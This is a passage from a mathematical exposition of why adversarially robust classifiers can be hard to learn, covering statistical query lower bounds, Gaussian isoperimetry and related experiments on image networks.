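Let u₁, …, u_k be the basis of a subspace U, and write tᵢ = uᵢ·x. The density of class 0 divided by the standard Gaussian density is the product of the k ratios A(tᵢ)/φ(tᵢ). For standard Gaussian x, the numbers tᵢ are independent, so the average of the squared product is the k-th power of a one-dimensional average. That average is 1 + χ²(A), and hence

B = (1 + χ²(A))ᵏ − 1.

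The ratio A/φ is at most a fixed power of m, so 1 + χ²(A) is too, and B is at most m^(Ck) for some constant C. B is smaller than this bound because the bumps of A have standard deviation 1/m and are about π/√m apart near the origin, which makes 1 + χ²(A) about 0.89√m, or roughly 9 when m = 100. Each additional hidden direction multiplies B by this factor. For anyone who knows the subspace, the k directions give independent evidence that the data are not Gaussian, and this evidence grows exponentially in k.

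### Expanding the correlation between two subspaces

Let v₁, …, v_k be the basis of a different subspace V in the family, and let a(t) = A(t)/φ(t) − 1 as before. The pairwise correlation is the average, over a standard Gaussian x, of the product of all the factors 1 + a(uᵢ·x) and 1 + a(vⱼ·x), minus 1. Multiplying out the product gives one term for each choice of a set I of directions from U and a set J of directions from V:

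E[ ∏_{i∈I} a(uᵢ·x) · ∏_{j∈J} a(vⱼ·x) ].

If both sets are empty, the term is 1, which cancels the −1. If only one is empty, the remaining factors are independent and each averages 0, so the term is 0. This leaves (2ᵏ − 1)² terms in which both sets contain at least one direction.

With one hidden direction in each subspace, only one term remains, and the Hermite calculation evaluates it exactly. With k directions, each vⱼ can overlap slightly with all the uᵢ at once. Bubeck and colleagues therefore replaced the Hermite calculation with a Taylor expansion, which they call "less precise" but which works for large k.

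In each term, we can assume that I has at least as many directions as J, because otherwise the same argument works with U and V exchanged.

1. Split each vⱼ into its projection pⱼ onto U, which has length at most η, and a remainder wⱼ perpendicular to U. Then vⱼ·x = wⱼ·x + pⱼ·x, and the second part is usually very small.
2. Expand a(vⱼ·x) in powers of pⱼ·x around the point wⱼ·x. The term of order l is the l-th derivative of a at wⱼ·x, times (pⱼ·x)ˡ/l!. The expansion runs up to order m and ends with a remainder of order m + 1.
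3. Multiply the expansions for all j in J, and consider first the products that contain no remainder. The derivatives depend only on the part of x perpendicular to U, which is independent of t₁, …, t_k. The powers of pⱼ·x are polynomials in t₁, …, t_k, because pⱼ lies in U. Every monomial in the product has degree at most m·|J|, where |J| is the number of directions in J.
4. Since |J| ≤ |I|, this degree is at most m·|I|. The |I| directions in I cannot all have a power above m, so at least one tᵢ has a power b ≤ m. It is independent of everything else in the product, so the average contains the factor E[a(t)·tᵇ] for a standard Gaussian t. This is the difference between the b-th moments of A and of the Gaussian, which is 0.

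Every product without a remainder therefore averages exactly 0. For example, suppose A matches three moments and I and J each contain two directions. The Taylor terms up to order 3 produce monomials of degree at most 6, such as t₁⁴t₂². The average of t₁⁴·a(t₁) may be nonzero, but the average of t₂²·a(t₂) is 0. A monomial could contribute a nonzero average only if both powers were at least 4, which would require a degree of at least 8.

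The relative sizes of I and J matter because, if I had one direction and J had two, a monomial could contain t₁⁶, and the matched moments would give no information about the average of t₁⁶·a(t₁). Exchanging the subspaces avoids this case because the expansion then yields at most three powers to distribute over two directions.

### Bounding the remainder

Each surviving product contains at least one remainder of order m + 1, so the small quantities pⱼ·x appear in it with total power L ≥ m + 1. The matched moments no longer help, because the remainder involves a derivative of the function a at an unknown point that depends on all of x, so the proof bounds the size of each factor instead.

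Because of the blur, each further derivative of a costs at most a fixed power of m. The quantity |pⱼ·x| is at most η times the length of the projection of x onto U, which is the length of a k-dimensional standard Gaussian vector. The average of the L-th power of this length is at most (k + L)ᴸ. Since L is at most k(m + 1), each of the L small factors contributes at most

η·k·(a fixed power of m),

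and this is at most d^(−c) for some constant c > 0 by the condition on η. With at least m + 1 such factors, the product is at most m^(Ck)·d^(−cm), after increasing C if necessary.

It remains to count the products. There are fewer than 4ᵏ pairs of sets I and J, and for each pair at most (m + 2)ᵏ ways to choose the orders of the Taylor terms. Both numbers are at most m to a constant multiple of k, so a larger C absorbs them:

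β ≤ m^(Ck)·d^(−cm).

The same calculation with B's density in place of A's covers class 1.

### Choosing m and k

In this bound on β, every hidden direction costs a power of m and every matched moment gains a power of d. The gain must outweigh the cost. Suppose that

k ≤ (c/4C) · m·log d/log m.

Then d^(−cm) is at most m^(−4Ck), so β is at most m^(−3Ck). If the tolerance τ is m^(−Ck), then τ² is at least 2β, and the counting lemma gives at least N·m^(−3Ck)/4 queries. If m and k are small enough powers of d, N is far larger than m^(3Ck), so the number of queries remains exponential. A coarser tolerance only makes the algorithm's task harder, but a finer one would let it detect the correlations that this bound allows.

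The robust classifier has a radius of about 0.22·√(k/m). With k as large as the condition allows, the radius is of order √(log d/log m), so a larger m means a smaller radius but a finer tolerance:

| Choice of m | Order of the radius | Finest tolerance covered |
|---|---|---|
| d^γ, for a small constant γ | √(1/γ) | 2 to the power −d^γ or finer |
| 2 to the power (log d)^(2ε) | (log d)^(1/2 − ε) | about 2^(−m), smaller than any fixed power of 1/d |
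| A large constant | √(log d) | a fixed power of 1/d |

Bubeck and colleagues use the first choice for their main theorem. Since γ can be as small as desired, this choice covers every constant radius, with exponentially many queries and an exponentially small tolerance. They mention the second as a way to make the radius grow with d. The third is too weak to rule out efficient learning, because polynomially many examples may be enough to answer queries at that tolerance.

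In the conference version, Bubeck and colleagues informally state the result with a radius of (log d)^0.49 and an exponentially small tolerance. The calculation does not support this combination. At that radius, log m can be at most of order (log d)^0.02, so m grows more slowly than any power of d, and the tolerance is superpolynomially but not exponentially small.

For d = 10⁶ and m = 100, √(log d/log m) is about 1.7, while a typical sample has length 1,000. The factor 0.22 reduces the radius to about 0.39, and the unstated constants c and C reduce it further. The radius in this formula also grows very slowly with d, since doubling it at fixed m means raising d to the fourth power.

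The method stops near √(log d) because k/m can be at most of order log d/log m, and log m is at least a constant. Adding directions beyond this point still moves the classes further apart, but the bound on β exceeds 1, so the counting lemma gives no useful result.

### A sharper bound and a larger radius

The factor m^(Ck) in the bound on β comes from the method of estimation, not from the distributions themselves. A lemma in the 2021 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues makes it possible to remove the factor.

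The lemma extends the Hermite calculation to k dimensions. The density ratio of class 0 can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials in t₁, …, t_k, and Wₛ denotes the sum of the squared coefficients of all polynomials of total degree s. The correlation between the distributions for U and V is then at most the sum of ηˢ·Wₛ over all s ≥ 1. The proof represents the part of degree s by its s-th derivatives, which form a constant array with s indices. Passing from one subspace to the other multiplies the array, once for each index, by the matrix of inner products uᵢ·vⱼ. This matrix multiplies the length of any vector by at most η, so s multiplications give the factor ηˢ.

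Both classes match all moments up to order 2m − 1, so Wₛ is 0 for s from 1 to 2m − 1. The remaining Wₛ add up to B, which gives

β ≤ η^(2m)·B.

The paper states its general bound in this form, and Diakonikolas and colleagues use the same form for truncated Gaussians. This form replaces several pages of Taylor expansion, but B still grows exponentially with k, so the radius would again be limited to order √(log d).

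The density ratio here is a product of k one-dimensional ratios, however, and the lemma gives more if we use this before adding up the parts. Let cᵢ be the coefficient of hᵢ in A/φ. The coefficient of a product of Hermite polynomials is the product of the separate coefficients, so the sum of ηˢ·Wₛ over all s ≥ 0 is the k-th power of the sum of ηⁱ·cᵢ². In one dimension, c₀ is 1 and the next 2m − 1 coefficients are 0. Therefore

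β ≤ (1 + η^(2m)·χ²(A))ᵏ − 1,

which is close to k·η^(2m)·χ²(A) as long as that number is small. The bound is now proportional to k instead of exponential in it, and the restriction on k/m disappears. The remaining requirement is that B, which really is exponential in k, stays well below N.

For m = 101, k = 2,000 and d = 10⁶, the robust classifier has a radius of 0.99 and B is about 10¹⁹⁰⁰. η^(2m)·B is below 1 only if η is less than 10⁻⁹, but two random subspaces of this size overlap by about 2√(k/d) = 0.09. With the same m and k, that form of the bound is useful only when d exceeds 10²². The product form allows η = 1/2. Standard estimates for the singular values of Gaussian matrices show that more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ subspaces have overlaps of at most 1/2, and β is below 10⁻⁵⁶. The counting lemma then requires more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ queries at a tolerance of 10⁻²⁸.

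For general d, we can again set η = 1/2 and let k be a small constant times d/log m. The family's size is then exponential in d, with N much larger than B, and β is about 4^(−m) up to factors polynomial in d. The radius is of order √(d/(m·log m)). With m = d^γ, this is nearly d^((1−γ)/2), and the tolerance is still exponentially small. The hidden-subspace task is therefore hard for statistical query algorithms even when a robust classifier withstands changes almost as large as the inputs. The limit near √(log d) comes from the 2018 estimate, and the lemma that removes it appeared two years after the conference version.

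### How large a radius would make learning easy

In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues asked whether (log d)^(1/2 − ε) was the largest possible radius for a hard task whose inputs have length about √d. They also considered tasks in which every pair of distributions has a classifier with a robust error of exactly 0 at radius Ψ(d). For these tasks, they asked how fast Ψ must grow before some polynomial-time algorithm is certain to find a classifier with a robust error of at most 1/3 at radius 1. A larger Ψ means that the classes are farther apart, so one might expect some robust classifier to be easy to find once Ψ is large enough.

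The product bound shows that even Ψ(d) = d^0.49 is not enough for statistical query algorithms. The hidden-subspace classes have a tiny robust error instead of none, but discarding the rare inputs that fall outside the separating sets removes it. This changes every query's average by much less than the tolerance, so the lower bound still holds. For efficient algorithms of any kind, the known answer depends on a cryptographic assumption. Later in 2018, Bubeck and colleagues described a task with a radius proportional to √d, the largest order possible. The conference version no longer lists the question as open.

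## Why the task is easy without robustness, and what this says about trained networks

No efficient statistical query algorithm can learn even an ordinary classifier for the hidden-subspace task, so the task alone doesn't show that robust learning is harder than ordinary learning. Bubeck and colleagues therefore add one coordinate to each input. This coordinate reveals the input's class, but an adversary can erase it with a small change.

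### A coordinate that reveals the class

Let (D₀, D₁) be a pair from the hidden-subspace task, and let ρ now stand for a small positive number. The enlarged task adds one coordinate to each input, for a total of d + 1. A class 0 input is (0, y) with y drawn from D₀, and a class 1 input is (ρ, y) with y drawn from D₁. A linear classifier that outputs 1 when the first coordinate exceeds ρ/2, and 0 otherwise, makes no errors on unaltered inputs.

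This classifier is the same for every pair in the family, so a learner could output it without looking at any data. But ordinary learning would stay easy even if an unknown rotation of the whole space hid the extra coordinate. The other d coordinates average 0 within each class, so the difference between the two class averages is a vector of length ρ that points along the extra coordinate. A learner can estimate this vector from a number of examples proportional to d/ρ².

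Standard training methods also find the extra coordinate. Bubeck and colleagues give linear support vector machines and logistic regression as examples. In logistic regression, suppose all weights start at 0 and each step uses the average gradient over the whole distribution. As long as the weights on the other coordinates are 0, the predicted probability is the same for all inputs of a class. Those coordinates average 0 within each class, so their gradients are 0, their weights stay at 0, and the trained classifier relies entirely on the extra coordinate.

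### Why robust learning remains hard

Suppose a classifier f has robust error at most δ on the enlarged task, at some radius r of at least ρ/2. Fix the first coordinate at ρ/2 and let g(y) = f(ρ/2, y). For y from D₀, the adversary can turn (0, y) into (ρ/2, y) with a change of length ρ/2. Since f has robust error at most δ, g(y) is 0 with probability at least 1 − δ. For y from D₁, the adversary can likewise turn (ρ, y) into (ρ/2, y), so g(y) is 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. Thus g solves the hidden-subspace task with ordinary error at most δ, without using the extra coordinate.

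A learner with access only to the hidden-subspace task can also simulate queries to the enlarged task. It runs the algorithm for the enlarged task, and for each query h that algorithm makes, the learner submits two, h(0, y) and h(ρ, y), as functions of y. It gives the algorithm the class 0 answer from the first and the class 1 answer from the second. Both answers are within the tolerance, so an oracle for the enlarged task could have returned them. An algorithm that learns robustly with Q queries therefore gives one that solves the hidden-subspace task with 2Q, and the lower bound falls by at most a factor of two.

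Bubeck and colleagues state their hardness result for every radius above ρ, the distance at which the adversary can turn a ρ into a 0. If the adversary instead moves both classes to the midpoint, a radius of ρ/2 is enough. The radius can't be lowered further, because the linear classifier withstands every change smaller than ρ/2. Robust learning is therefore trivial at radii below ρ/2 and takes exponentially many queries from ρ/2 onwards.

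The lower bound for the hidden-subspace task applies even if the learner only has to find a robust classifier that does slightly better than guessing.

For example, take d = 10⁶, m = 101 and k = 2,000, as in the previous section, and let ρ = 0.01. A typical input has length 1,000. The linear classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but a change slightly longer than 0.005 is enough to make it misclassify any input. The classifier that uses the hidden subspace and ignores the extra coordinate withstands changes of length 0.99. By the product bound, a statistical query algorithm needs more than 10⁴⁹⁹⁹ queries of tolerance 10⁻²⁸ to find any classifier that withstands changes of length 0.005.

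### From Euclidean length to the maximum norm

Experiments on images mostly use the maximum norm. Bubeck and colleagues transfer their result to this norm by replacing every input x with Hx, where H is a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Such matrices exist whenever the dimension D is a power of two, and adding a few Gaussian coordinates brings the task to such a dimension. Multiplying a vector by H scales its length by √D.

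After the transform, the robust classifier has the same radius r, now measured in the maximum norm. A change to Hx of maximum norm r has Euclidean length at most r√D. Undoing the transform divides this length by √D, so the corresponding change in x has Euclidean length at most r, which the original classifier is robust to.

The adversary can still erase the extra coordinate. Shifting that coordinate of x by ρ/2 shifts Hx by ρ/2 times one column of H. Every entry of that column is +1 or −1, so the change has maximum norm exactly ρ/2. Any learner can apply or undo H, so a query about x can be rewritten as a query about Hx, and vice versa.

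The drawback is that the inputs grow. Each coordinate of Hx is a sum of all D coordinates of x with varying signs, so its standard deviation is about √D, and the largest coordinate is of order √(D log D). At D = 2²⁰ (about a million), a radius of 1 is only a thousandth of a coordinate's standard deviation, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 radius lets every colour value change by about 3% of its full range. The product bound compensates for most of this loss because it allows Euclidean radii nearly proportional to √D.

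### The full theorem

With the extra coordinate in place, Bubeck and colleagues prove the following for all sufficiently small constants ρ and γ. There is a family of exponentially many pairs of distributions such that:

1. Nearly all inputs have Euclidean length at most of order √d.
2. Every pair has a classifier with a robustness radius of order √(1/γ) and an exponentially small robust error. A number of examples proportional to d is enough to learn one with the same radius and a robust error of 1%.
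3. Every pair has a linear classifier that is not robust but that an algorithm can learn in polynomial time.
4. At every radius above ρ, learning a classifier with a robust error of 1% takes at least 2 to the power dᶜ statistical queries for some constant c > 0, even if the tolerance is as small as 2 to the power −d^(c′γ) for another constant c′ > 0.

The two radii are independent. A small γ makes the robust classifier in the second item very robust, and a small ρ makes even slight robustness hard to learn.

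The formal theorem is the same in the 2018 preprint and the 2019 conference version, but the informal summaries differ. The 2018 summary states the result for any constant radius, which follows from the theorem when γ is small enough. The 2019 summary gives a radius of (log d)^0.49, which the theorem does not support at an exponentially small tolerance.

### The enlarged task as a model of image classification

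Based on this theorem, Bubeck and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may be "an unavoidable byproduct of computational limitations of learning algorithms". The enlarged task resembles image classification. In both, ordinary training quickly finds an accurate classifier, but a tiny change to the input makes it fail, and training does not find a robust classifier, although one exists. Standard training also largely fits the statistical query model, apart from the exception for very precise gradients, so the theorem covers roughly the methods people use.

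However, the resemblance is partly built into the construction. The extra coordinate has nothing to do with hidden subspaces. Attaching it to any task that is hard to learn would, by the same reduction, make the task easy to learn but hard to learn robustly. Bubeck and colleagues reused this approach in 2019 for a task based on cryptography. The theorem is therefore relevant to images only if image classes also differ in two ways, one fragile and easy to find, the other robust and intractable to find.

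Results on CIFAR-10 only partly fit this description. In the enlarged task, no efficient statistical query algorithm does noticeably better than guessing once the radius reaches ρ/2. On CIFAR-10, the best network in Bunzel's comparison classifies about 75% of attacked images correctly, while guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Adversarial training evidently finds many robust differences between image classes. Computational hardness could explain at most the remaining gap between networks and people, and that gap may have other causes.

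Bubeck and colleagues' main open problem is to prove a similar result for natural distributions. They consider this particularly challenging because nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images should look like. Other explanations start from trained networks and are easier to test.

### Predictive but fragile features

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on features that predict the class but that small changes can reverse. A feature, meaning a function of the input, is useful if it correlates with the label on average, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change within the radius r. The extra coordinate is useful but not robustly useful. If the labels are −1 and +1, the average product of the label and x₁ − ρ/2 is ρ/2. Under attack it falls to ρ/2 − r, which is negative once r exceeds ρ/2.

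Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the main experiments behind this theory. In one, they slightly altered each training image until a network assigned it to the next class in the list, then labelled the image with that class. Every image looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained only on these images did clearly better than chance on ordinary test images with correct labels. The small alterations must therefore contain real information about the classes.

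The same experiment would succeed in the enlarged task. The attack would change the first coordinate from 0 to ρ or from ρ to 0, the new labels would match the changed coordinate, and a fresh learner would recover the accurate linear classifier. So the experiment supports the view that networks use fragile features, but it cannot show why they don't use robust ones. Robust features might be intractable to find, or training might not favor them.

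In a companion experiment, Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the training images from the internal representation of an adversarially trained network, to keep mainly robust features. Ordinary training on these images gave some robustness, but at a radius of 8/255 the robust accuracy was only 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt images still contained fragile features, which could explain the gap. The experiment does not measure how hard robust features are to find from the original images, because an adversarially trained network had already found them. The robustness gained by ordinary training might still suggest that robust features are easy to learn once fragile ones are weaker.

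Some adversarial examples do not involve predictive features. To detect them, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. If an altered image hardly affects the outputs of these four, the attack has exploited a flaw specific to the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug. They also designed alterations that would not carry over to the other networks. Applying the random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts from training restored the correct label for about 86% of these images, while images from a standard attack kept the wrong label 95% of the time. Bugs accounted for a sizeable share of successful attacks at small radii, and fragile features dominated at larger ones. The lower bound does not explain bugs, because in the enlarged task every classifier that relies on the extra coordinate has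 the same weakness.

Superposition may explain how fragility arises inside the network. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that in artificial settings, packing many features into few dimensions is enough to make a network vulnerable, because a change aimed at one feature also disturbs others. Networks trained on similar data pack their features in similar ways, which would explain why attacks transfer between them. Gorton and Lewis found signs of the same link in a standard image network. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarially trained models drop fragile features because each feature that an attack reverses adds to the training loss. A robust learner in the enlarged task must likewise ignore the extra coordinate, which leaves it with a problem it cannot solve.

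### Gradient training on clustered data

A robust classifier may also be easy to find, but gradient training may find a non-robust one instead. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved this for two-layer networks on clustered data. Their data form k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If each class has a constant share of the clusters, then once gradient flow reaches a small enough training loss, it converges to a network that classifies new inputs correctly but that a change of order √(d/k) can fool. Another network of the same kind withstands changes of length √d/8.

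A linear classifier shows where the difference comes from. Its weights are the sum of all k centres, each with a plus or minus sign for its class, divided by d. If the centres are exactly perpendicular, each centre scores +1 or −1. The weight vector has length √(k/d), so a change of length √(d/k) along it, toward the other class, brings the score to 0. For d = 10⁶ and k = 1,600, this length is 25. The robust network has one neuron per cluster, which responds only to inputs near that cluster's centre, so an adversary gains nothing by pushing along all the centres at once and needs a change of more than 125. Frei and colleagues show that the trained network, although not linear, is sensitive to all k directions in the same way as the linear classifier. A single change, with its sign depending on the class, fools it on almost every input, and the same change works on every network to which gradient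 flow can converge.

If the clusters are tight, the nearest-neighbour rule classifies new inputs correctly and withstands changes of order √d, or about 700 in the example. Computational hardness therefore cannot explain why the usual training method fails to produce a robust classifier here. This data set illustrates the fourth explanation on the list of Bubeck and colleagues, that an efficient algorithm for robust learning exists but the usual training method is a different one.

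An earlier paper, *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), proved a similar result for attacks on the training examples themselves. Later, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that, in a similar setting, gradient descent makes each neuron's weights an average of many cluster centres. But if the labels name the cluster instead of only the class, the same kind of training leads to a network whose radius is of order √d, the best possible. Finer labels also improved robustness in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) keeps the class labels and changes the function each neuron computes, which steers training towards robust networks.

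The success of finer labels does not rule out computational hardness on images, because finer labels would also make the hidden-subspace task easy. The lower bound for that task depends on two-class labels carrying little information. If each label also included the sign of the input's coordinate along u₁, the average of all inputs with a positive coordinate would point along u₁. A learner could find every hidden direction this way.

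These theorems concern two-layer networks and data in nearly perpendicular clusters, which resembles photographs no more than the hidden-subspace data does. But they prove that even without a computational barrier, the pattern seen in practice can arise: training finds an accurate but fragile network although a robust one exists.

### The dimension of what a network sees as a class

Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sample this set by starting from random noise and changing it step by step until the network's confidence passes the threshold. They measure the samples' participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. If the samples vary equally in p directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is p. The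 figure of 3,060 dimensions for a standard CIFAR-10 network is this ratio, and the ratio for natural images of a class is about 10.

Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust ones. Salvatore and colleagues' explanation is that high-dimensional classes lie close to every image. They support this with a simplified model in which the expected squared distance from a random point to a class falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension of the class rises to 3,072.

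The correlation fits this explanation but does not prove that high dimension causes fragility. The sampling method also links the measurements of dimension and distance. If a class lies very close to every noise image, the search stops almost where it started, and the samples vary in nearly all directions because the starting noise does.

The work does suggest that images differ greatly from the hard task. In the hidden-subspace task, each class has variance 1 in every direction, so its participation ratio is d. A lower bound that is exponential in a power of the dimension would mean little for images if only 10 or 20 dimensions mattered. But the participation ratio gives almost no weight to directions with little variance, and such directions can still determine the class. The extra coordinate does so even though its variance over both classes together is only ρ²/4.

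## Exactly Gaussian inputs with noisy labels

The hidden-subspace data only resemble Gaussian data. They form clusters, and the robust classifier's boundary runs through the nearly empty gaps between them. Exactly Gaussian inputs have no such gaps, which limits how robust any classifier can be but also makes robust classifiers easier to find than in the hidden-subspace task. Noisy labels can still make learning computationally demanding.

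### The limit set by Gaussian isoperimetry

Let Φ(a) be the probability that a one-dimensional standard Gaussian is at most a. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality concerns the points within distance s of a set A. It states that, among all sets with the same Gaussian probability, a halfspace has the smallest such neighbourhood. The halfspace x₁ ≤ a has probability Φ(a), and its neighbourhood is x₁ ≤ a + s, so for every set A

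P(within s of A) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(A)) + s).

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi applied this inequality to the random noise fed into an image generator. Here it applies directly to the data being classified. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian, the two classes are equally likely, and a classifier f has robust error δ at Euclidean radius r.

1. Let G be the set of points around which f outputs 1 everywhere within distance r. At least a share 1 − δ of class 1 lies in G, so P(G) ≥ (1 − δ)/2.
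2. Let H be the set of points that have some point labelled 1 within distance r. At most a share δ of class 0 lies in H, so P(H) ≤ (1 + δ)/2.
3. Every point within 2r of G belongs to H, because the midpoint of the connecting segment is within r of G and therefore has label 1.
4. By the isoperimetric inequality, Φ⁻¹(P(H)) is at least Φ⁻¹(P(G)) + 2r. Since Φ⁻¹((1 − δ)/2) is the negative of Φ⁻¹((1 + δ)/2), this gives r ≤ Φ⁻¹((1 + δ)/2), or

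δ ≥ 2Φ(r) − 1.

The robust error is therefore at least 8% at radius 0.1, 38% at radius 0.5, 68% at radius 1 and 95% at radius 2. The bound does not depend on the dimension, so even at d = 3,072, where a typical input has length 55, no classifier of balanced classes is robust at radius 2. A halfspace through the origin attains the bound if it labels all unaltered inputs correctly, so no balanced labelling of Gaussian inputs allows more robustness than one with a flat boundary.

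### Boundary volume and boundary profile

Some inputs are always vulnerable, so the useful measure is how quickly their share grows with r. The boundary volume of a classifier at radius r is the probability that the classifier gives some point within distance r of an input x a different label from x. The share of inputs that an adversary can make the classifier mislabel is at most the ordinary error plus the boundary volume.

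For a halfspace v·x ≥ b with ‖v‖ = 1, the boundary volume is at most the probability that v·x lies within r of b. Since v·x is a standard Gaussian, its density never exceeds 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4. An interval of length 2r therefore has probability at most 2r/√(2π), or about 0.8r.

A rule has boundary profile K if its boundary volume is at most Kr at every radius r. A halfspace has a profile of 0.8, and by isoperimetry no balanced rule has a smaller one. A rule that switches its label at w parallel hyperplanes has a profile of at most 0.8w, because every vulnerable input lies near one of them. The profile is closely related to the Gaussian surface area of the boundary, which is the limit of the boundary volume divided by 2r as r shrinks to 0. Learning theorists have used surface area since 2008 to bound the resources needed for learning, at first without considering adversaries.

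### Learning with polynomials

In agnostic learning, the labels need not follow any rule in the class. If the best rule in the class has error opt, the learner must output a classifier with error at most opt + ε. The standard method for Gaussian inputs is L₁ polynomial regression. The learner finds the polynomial p of degree at most ℓ that minimises the average of |p(x) − y|, where each label y is −1 or +1. It then picks a random threshold between −1 and +1 and outputs +1 where p exceeds the threshold and −1 elsewhere.

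Once p is clipped to [−1, 1], a random threshold misclassifies an example (x, y) with probability |p(x) − y|/2. If some polynomial p approximates the best rule f with E|f − p| ≤ 2ε, the average of |p(x) − y| is at most 2·opt + 2ε, so the expected error is at most opt + ε. The running time is about d^ℓ, since a polynomial of degree ℓ in d variables has roughly that many coefficients. For halfspaces, a degree of order 1/ε² is enough.

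This is slow even for modest accuracy. For a halfspace through the origin and ε = 0.1, the required degree is about 20. At d = 3,072, a polynomial of that degree has more than 10⁵¹ coefficients.

### Labels that look random to every low-degree polynomial

In the 2021 paper that also contains the sharper correlation lemma, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no statistical query algorithm can do much better than regression. Let f be a rule that depends on few variables, and let ℓ be the smallest degree of a polynomial p with E|f − p| < 2ε. Suppose the class contains every rotated copy of f and ε is not too small compared with d. Then agnostic learning requires either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of d to a negative power proportional to ℓ. Regression succeeds at the same threshold of 2ε.

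The hard labels come from a function g with values between −1 and +1, where g(t) is the average label of inputs whose coordinate along a hidden direction is t. The function must be uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below ℓ and still correlate with f. For any such g and any polynomial p of degree below ℓ,

E[g·f] = E[g·(f − p)] ≤ E|f − p|,

so g can correlate with f only if low-degree polynomials approximate f badly. Linear programming duality gives the converse, that the largest possible value of E[g·f] equals the smallest possible value of E|f − p|. The program has infinitely many variables and constraints, so the proof needs a separation theorem from functional analysis, the Hahn–Banach theorem, instead of the textbook duality theorem. It shows that a suitable g exists without constructing it.

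For a halfspace and ℓ = 3, the best g equals +1 for t between 0 and 1.18 and for t below −1.18, and −1 elsewhere. It is uncorrelated with 1 and t² because g(−t) = −g(t), and with t because switching at 1.18 makes the contributions to the average of t·g(t) cancel. The halfspace t > 0 still gives the right label for 76% of inputs. For ℓ = 5, g switches at 0, ±0.93 and ±1.96, and the halfspace is right for 70% of inputs. As ℓ grows, the intervals between switches become narrower and the correlation between g and the halfspace falls roughly as 0.9/√ℓ. Setting this equal to 2ε gives a degree of about 0.2/ε², which is 20 for ε = 0.1 and 2,000 for ε = 0.01.

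These labels are deterministic, and are "noisy" only in the sense that they sometimes disagree with the best halfspace. The disagreements are placed so that they hide the halfspace's direction. By contrast, a statistical query algorithm can correct for random noise that flips each label independently with a known probability.

### Each class as a hidden-direction distribution

Let v be the hidden direction. Half the labels are +1, and the inputs have density (1 + g(v·x)) times the Gaussian density given label +1, and (1 − g(v·x)) times it given label −1. Each class therefore has a hidden-direction distribution that matches the first ℓ − 1 moments of the Gaussian. The reference distribution has Gaussian inputs and labels from fair coin tosses. Since g² is at most 1, the correlation bound for hidden directions implies that the tasks with directions u and v have pairwise correlation at most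 |u·v|^ℓ.

The counting lemma applies as before. In 10,000 dimensions there are e¹⁰⁰ directions with pairwise overlaps of at most 0.2. With ℓ = 21, the pairwise correlations are below 10⁻¹⁴, and the best halfspace has an error of about 40%. Distinguishing these labels from coin tosses takes more than 10³¹ queries at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, although a learner could answer each query by averaging over about 10¹² examples.

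As before, a learner could solve this detection problem with one more query. If its classifier's error is within 5 percentage points of the best halfspace's, that error is about 45%, whereas every classifier has an error of exactly 50% on coin-toss labels.

The bound applies only to learners that must reach error opt + ε. Polynomial-time algorithms can learn halfspaces on Gaussian inputs with error at most a constant times opt, plus ε, but this guarantee is vacuous on the hard examples because opt is close to one half.

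### The cost for rules with boundary profile K

Rules with more boundaries need polynomials of higher degree. Near the origin, a polynomial of degree ℓ cannot reproduce details much narrower than 1/√ℓ, so it is inaccurate in a strip of about that width around each boundary. With w boundaries, the total error is of order w/√ℓ, so reducing it to ε requires a degree of order w²/ε².

To prove this, Diakonikolas and colleagues construct a distribution D on the line that matches the first ℓ moments of the Gaussian, has at most twice its density, and almost completely avoids every second stripe, where each stripe is about 1/√ℓ wide. They start with independent standard Gaussian numbers, whose count is proportional to ℓ. The Gaussian density is at least 0.24 on the interval from 0 to 1, so each number can be drawn from the uniform distribution on that interval with probability 0.24, and from a suitable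 remaining distribution otherwise. If more than ℓ of the numbers are uniform, the construction keeps only outcomes in which the fractional part of the total is below one half.

Any ℓ of these numbers remain independent Gaussians, because at least one uniform number lies outside the chosen ℓ and makes the fractional part of the total uniform whatever values the chosen ones take. The first ℓ moments of the total involve products of at most ℓ of the numbers, so these moments do not change. Dividing the total by the square root of the number of terms gives D.

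Let f equal 1 on w/2 of the avoided stripes near the origin and 0 elsewhere. Its average is of order w/√ℓ under the Gaussian and almost 0 under D. Any polynomial p of degree at most ℓ has the same average under both distributions, so the two averages of f − p differ by the same amount as those of f. Since D is at most twice as dense as the Gaussian, this difference is at most E|f − p|, which is therefore at least of order w/√ℓ.

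This f switches its label w times along one direction, so its profile is at most 0.8w. Lange and colleagues conclude that agnostically learning the class of all rules with profile K costs

d^Ω(K²/ε²),

where Ω(·) stands for at least a constant times the expression in brackets. They measure cost by the number of queries divided by the square of the smallest tolerance, and they restrict the parameters so that exponentially many queries would not be cheaper. The bound does not require the learner's output to be robust. The best rules in the class are robust at small radii, and finding even a fragile classifier of similar accuracy is already this expensive.

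### Robust learning of halfspaces

Polynomial regression matches this complexity but can return a very fragile classifier, even when the classifier's accuracy is competitive with the best halfspace's. For example, the sign of the product of 100 coordinates is a polynomial rule of degree 100, and an adversary can change its label by moving any one coordinate across 0. At radius 0.01, the adversary can change the label of about 55% of inputs, compared with less than 1% for a halfspace.

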